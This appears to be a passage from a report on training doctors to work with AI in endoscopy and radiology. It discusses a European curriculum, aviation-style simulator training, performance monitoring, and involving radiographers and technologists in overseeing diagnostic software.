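European endoscopists have begun to set out what users of AI should learn. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, is their society's official position. Its six statements call for basic skill in endoscopy before using AI, some understanding of how AI works, and practical training on approved systems. Under the curriculum, endoscopists should also learn about automation bias and its opposite, the tendency to ignore a program after seeing it make a mistake. They should not rely on AI alone, and hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI.

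A task force of 25 specialists drafted the statements, and a larger group voted on them anonymously, with agreement ranging from 90 to 99 percent. The votes show that experts interested in AI support the ideas, but not that the ideas work. The task force had intended to grade the evidence but found too few prospective studies, so it relied on expert opinion. It found no study of training that aimed to improve how clinicians work with AI, and it couldn't recommend whether trainees should start with AI or learn without it first. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence, although the six endoscopists compared in Poland did no worse for having trained with it.

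The monitoring statement is probably the most useful of the six, because a hospital can't tell whether its endoscopists have lost skill if nobody recorded how they performed before the software arrived. Mori and colleagues add that a hospital might need a "washout" period without AI to see how the software has affected endoscopists' own ability, and should consider removing the software if it does harm. Most endoscopy units already calculate detection rates, so monitoring would take little extra work. Radiology departments would have more trouble, because they have no measure as convenient for most of what they read.

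### Flight simulators for doctors

Ong and colleagues, a group of eye specialists and aviation experts, report that pilots in the European Union must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. They want doctors who use AI to practise in a similar way, including on cases where the AI fails, and to have their performance measured regularly. Medicine is still discussing such requirements, but it has a few precedents, such as Britain's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly measures the accuracy of the people who grade its photographs.

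At the pilots' rate, each radiologist would spend 16 hours a year in simulation. A department with 20 radiologists would give up 320 hours, or eight weeks of one person's work, and someone would have to prepare the cases. That seems manageable for a large hospital but awkward for a small one. Reading images is easier to simulate than flying, because a stored mammogram looks the same in a test as it does in the clinic. Simulating a colonoscopy would need more equipment, because the doctor has to steer the scope.

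Pilots' manual skills seem to survive automation fairly well, but pilots are weaker at working out what has gone wrong. If doctors are similar, an hour spent diagnosing a program's failures would be more useful to them than an hour of reading with the program off. Pilots also have a clear rule for when they don't understand what the aircraft is doing: they reduce the automation step by step until they do. A radiologist can ignore the program's marks on a screen, but she can't bring back a second human reader if the hospital no longer employs one.

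Ong and colleagues argue by analogy with aviation, and they concede that patients vary more than aircraft do and that aviation has stronger central bodies to enforce its rules. Simulator training hasn't eliminated the problem in aviation. In 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines flight relied on an automatic throttle they had set wrongly, and crashed at San Francisco because they didn't notice how slow the aircraft had become.

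### Sharing the check with technical staff

Most of these remedies rely on the clinician alone to catch mistakes, but technical staff often have information that the clinician lacks. A sonographer knows that she never got a clear view of the nodule, and a technologist may be the first to notice that the program has behaved oddly since an update. A joint team would give them a recognised way to report these problems, and would include someone from informatics who could check whether the program's behaviour had really changed.

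The team would have to hold some meetings, and radiologists would have to give up some of their exclusivity. The evidence for it is indirect. In Black and colleagues' model of the CT scanners, hospitals do better when both groups learn together, and surgical teams that trained jointly did best with less-invasive surgery, but neither example involved AI. At the Danish knee clinic, the project team considered having radiographers check the program, but the radiologist who had suggested it soon withdrew the idea.

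European law may reopen that question. The Act refers to the people who oversee a program as "natural persons" and doesn't require them to be doctors, so a hospital could give radiographers part of the job. But the hospital would also have to give them the competence, training and authority to do it. A radiographer doesn't have much authority if she has to read out a program's diagnosis and must find a senior colleague before she can withhold it. British reporting radiographers would be much better placed to reject a program's diagnosis.
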